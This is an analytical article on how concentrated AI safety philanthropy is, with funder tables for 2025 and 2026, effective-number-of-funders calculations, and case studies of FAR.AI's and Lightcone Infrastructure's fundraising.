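Anthropic's employees had given away billions of dollars in shares by October 2026, but little of that money appears yet in counts of AI safety grants. The most complete public count is the *ai safety funder bulletin*. Its edition of 1 November 2026 gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
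| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 |
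| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026. Two of the smaller funders are fairly new. Astralis, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. The GTR fund belongs to a Berlin foundation co-founded by the technology investor Jan Beckers. In September 2026 he committed €50 million, to be spent over three to seven years.

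### The effective number of funders

Most of the thirteen funders are tiny compared with the largest, so a simple count overstates how diversified the funding is. The effective number of funders corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares, so ten equal funders count as ten, but ten funders count as little more than one if a single funder gives nearly all the money.

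For 2025 the calculation is:

1. Coefficient Giving's share is 0.722, and its square is 0.522.
2. Longview's share is 0.106, and its square is 0.011.
3. The squares of all the other shares add up to about 0.008.
4. The total is 0.541, and 1 ÷ 0.541 = 1.85.

The 2026 forecasts give a sum of 0.330 and an effective number of 3.0. If they are right, the field will have gone from the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders to about three in one year.

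The square of Coefficient Giving's share makes up almost all of the sum in both years, so dividing the remaining money among more funders would barely change the effective number. The table treats Longview as one funder, although it advises many donors. If its $200 million came from thousands of people giving equal amounts, the effective number for 2026 would rise only from 3.0 to 3.1. When one funder has a share *s*, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*s*², however many others there are. For it to reach five, Coefficient Giving's share would have to fall below 45 percent. If Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion, everyone else would have to give at least $1.24 billion, compared with the $852 million expected.

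### How far to trust these figures

The improvement depends on forecasts. Funders other than Coefficient Giving gave $157 million in 2025, and in the table they give more than five times as much in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for the largest part of the increase. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. If it gave only $130 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 58 percent and the effective number would be 2.8.

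Forecasts have also changed a lot within the year. The summer edition of the *ai safety funder bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at about $350 million. The November figure of $200 million comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since removed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, had planned to give $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds but recommended $63 million in the main one alone.

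Dustin Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that $63 million, having joined Jaan Tallinn as a second funder of the round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also comes from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple will supply 56 percent of the field's money, and the effective number is about 2.9, only slightly lower than the count by grantmaker. None of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money came from the couple in 2025, but nearly half did a year later, although the fund's evaluators still made the recommendations.

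Coefficient Giving's share of the total also depends on what counts as AI safety. Its $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which probably went to other causes. Counting only the AI fund would put its share at 67 percent and the effective number at 2.1. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, whose grants page lists eight grants worth $7.1 million for that year, and has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Adding those eight grants and an assumed $20 million for Astralis would lower the share from 67 percent to about 64 percent.

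Other errors make Coefficient Giving look smaller than it is. Its public database omits some of its largest grants, including the $160 million for Resolution. BlueDot is listed as a separate funder but received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving. But several of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments cover two or three years, so comparing them with other funders' yearly giving exaggerates its share. The compiler doubts that the double counting changes the broad picture, and none of the corrections for 2026 brings Coefficient Giving's share below half.

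More of the growth came from established donors than from new ones. The compiler noted in the summer that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and that public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Beckers's foundation has made grants since 2023, so his €50 million also partly fits this pattern.

It is harder to tell whether dependence has fallen over a longer period. A narrow count for 2023, mainly of research on advanced AI, attributes $46 million to Open Philanthropy, $30 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million to the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's share of that total was 57 percent, lower than its 72 percent in the broader count for 2025. The difference may come entirely from the counts' different definitions, but these figures don't show steady progress.

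### How large is the field?

Open Philanthropy's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that donors gave between $450 million and $750 million to AI safety and security in 2024. Contributions from known funders add up to only about $230–250 million, or less if some money is counted twice. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and training. Longview directed less than $30 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $24 million or $41 million, depending on which of its own totals is used, and the Future of Life Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave roughly $13 million.

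Part of the gap is probably policy work, which the $168 million doesn't appear to include. Open Philanthropy could also see private gifts that outsiders can't. But if the total was $450 million and Open Philanthropy gave only $168 million, its share would have been 37 percent, which fits poorly with its statement that it and Good Ventures were a concentrated share of the field's funding. Its estimate of the total must therefore include either much more of its own money or a wider range of work than its later figures do.

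Manifund's database Trace, launched in August 2026, has the broadest coverage, recording $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders since 2007. Because the effective number of funders is only about three, a simple count of donors is almost useless for measuring how dependent the field is.

### Why large organisations find it hard to diversify

In late 2024, two years after FTX collapsed, a forum post argued that most sizeable effective altruist organisations could not diversify even if they tried. It used this estimate of the movement's funding in 2023, across all causes:

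| Source | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 691 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 33 |
| Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic Ventures) | 15 (estimate) |
| Individual donors | 15 (estimate) |
| EA Funds | 14 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 8.3 |
| Nonlinear Network | 1.5 |

Open Philanthropy supplied 89 percent of this funding. If the organisations that received it had no other income, Open Philanthropy also supplied 89 percent of their combined budgets. Some could have relied on Open Philanthropy for a smaller share only if others relied on it for a larger one.

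If the organisations spend $100 million in total and Open Philanthropy provides $89 million of it, other funders provide $11 million. A group with a $400,000 budget can easily raise half of it from those funders, but a group with a $40 million budget would need $20 million, which is more than they give in total. The author thought that organisations spending less than $500,000 a year could diversify, those spending up to $5 million would struggle, and larger ones had almost no chance.

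Finding enough large new donors seemed unlikely. The author estimated that only about 100 people or families could give as much as Moskovitz and Tuna. If a tenth of the movement's roughly 10,000 members took high-paying jobs to donate, they might give $25–50 million a year, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave. The alternatives were to spend less, charge for services or accept the dependence. An organisation that gets half its income from Open Philanthropy could do without that money by halving its spending, but few employees would welcome the pay cuts. The author favoured doing a little of everything, but mostly accepting the dependence.

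Several replies challenged the table. It left out GiveWell, which recommends global health charities and had raised $318 million, because many of its donors have no tie to the movement. Including GiveWell would have cut Open Philanthropy's share to 63 percent, but would have counted some money twice. One commenter worked for an organisation staffed almost entirely by effective altruists but funded mostly by a donor whom nobody considers an effective altruist. The author replied that adding another such donor might lower Open Philanthropy's share from 89 to 85 percent. Others pointed out that groups can raise money outside the movement, and that each dollar raised there is worth more because it doesn't come at the expense of another effective charity.

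The author called Good Ventures a lucky outlier that couldn't be repeated. In the most important reply, a commenter guessed that Anthropic's founders and early employees had set aside at least $1 billion for effective altruist projects. Two years later, the founders' pledge alone was worth more than $100 billion, though it is still unknown how much will go to these causes.

The argument about averages is sound for any fixed set of funders, and it gives a useful test for AI safety. Suppose every organisation wanted Coefficient Giving to supply no more than half its budget. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's grants came to $409 million and other funding to only $157 million, so at least $252 million of those grants would have had to go to groups over the limit or stay unspent. On the 2026 forecasts, that minimum falls to $148 million. The actual amount will be larger, because some of the other money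 goes to groups that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund. Still, far more organisations could meet the limit in 2026 than in 2025.

### FAR.AI: five funders, unknown shares

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, appears to have diversified its funding. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced commitments made in 2025 and named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The money would let it expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30, start a technical governance team and support at least 20 fellows a year. It also expected the range of funders to protect its independence and help it withstand changes in funding.

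FAR.AI didn't publish how much each funder gave, so it's unclear how well protected it is against losing one. Judging by the other funders' usual grants, it probably still depended on Coefficient Giving for most of the money, unless the Georgetown think tank gave a very large amount. Schmidt Sciences averaged about $370,000 per project in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $390,000 per grant, and the AI Safety Fund about $450,000 in its latest awards. Three times the average from each would total around $3.6 million, or 12 percent of $30 million. The other 88 percent would have to come from Coefficient Giving and the think tank.

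The five funders' sources of money also overlap. Open Philanthropy has funded the Georgetown think tank, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund lists Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and four AI companies among its backers. The five therefore depend mainly on Good Ventures, the Schmidts, Tallinn and the companies. If Good Ventures left, FAR.AI would still benefit from having some income and some supporters who know its work, but it might have to give up most of its expansion.

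### Lightcone Infrastructure: many small donors and little security

Lightcone Infrastructure had to find new donors because it had lost Good Ventures as a funder. In November 2024 it asked the public for $3 million to cover the following year. It had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending at that rate. The campaign raised just over $2 million. More donations arrived during 2025, enough to cover the $3.1 million it spent beyond its earnings.

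Lightcone Infrastructure had to raise money again a year later, and again it had less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, it expected to close and sell Lighthaven, its conference campus. By June 2026, its page *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, just above that minimum. The page covers only one donation platform, so the total was probably higher.

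The only donor count comes from an earlier copy of the page, from around March, which showed that 64 supporters had given Lightcone Infrastructure $1,404,191, or about $22,000 each. Small gifts alone could not have produced that average, so wealthy individuals probably gave most of the money. Lightcone hasn't published a list of the largest gifts, but one supporter announced a $50,000 donation, and part of the campus garden is named after someone who gave $150,000.

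Lightcone also charges for services, as the 2024 argument recommended. Lighthaven brought in about $3.2 million from events and programmes in 2025 and cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest. But about $1.2 million of the income came from one customer, the training programme MATS, which was moving to its own building in 2026. MATS has received money from Open Philanthropy, so part of its rent probably came indirectly from the funder that Lightcone was trying to replace.

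Lightcone's work for other funders also ruled out some sources of funding. As of 2024, it had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, to avoid a conflict of interest, because Oliver Habryka helped to run the fund.

FAR.AI can plan to hire 15 researchers, but it probably depends on one funder keeping its promises. Lightcone, by contrast, seems able to survive the loss of any single donor, but it has twice come within weeks of running out of money.

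### What diversification costs

Replacing one big grant usually takes several small ones. The *ai safety funder bulletin* has enough data to estimate average grants in 2025:

| Funder | Average grant | Grants needed to replace one from Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.76 million | 1 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $390,000 | 4.5 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $370,000 | 4.8 |
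| Manifund (per project) | $41,000 | 43 |

Each funder wants its own application and usually its own report. If these take 40 hours per grant, a director who replaces one average Coefficient Giving grant with five from Schmidt Sciences spends about 160 more hours on paperwork, or four working weeks. She also has to apply for more grants than she needs, because most applications fail. One new programme run through Manifund, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33, at an average of about $30,000.

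Public appeals take time too. Lightcone's main post for its second campaign ran to almost 15,000 words and quoted earlier comments from people assessing whether Lightcone deserved donations. One asked whether the staff had considered halving their pay, since six people cost $1.4 million a year. Another wanted to support the campus but not LessWrong, and a third thought new features on the site might do more harm than good. This scrutiny has some value, because 64 donors can raise doubts that a single foundation might overlook, but each donor can also want Lightcone to be a different kind of organisation.

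Having several funders also means waiting for several decisions. Schmidt Sciences had expected to choose the winners of two 2026 competitions by the summer but had announced none by November. The company that administers the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that its 2026 round had caused confusion and delays, and that it had not processed some grants its evaluators recommended. Within days of publishing the results, the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. An organisation that needs all of its funders to pay on time can therefore be less secure over six months than one with a single reliable donor, even if it is much safer over five years.
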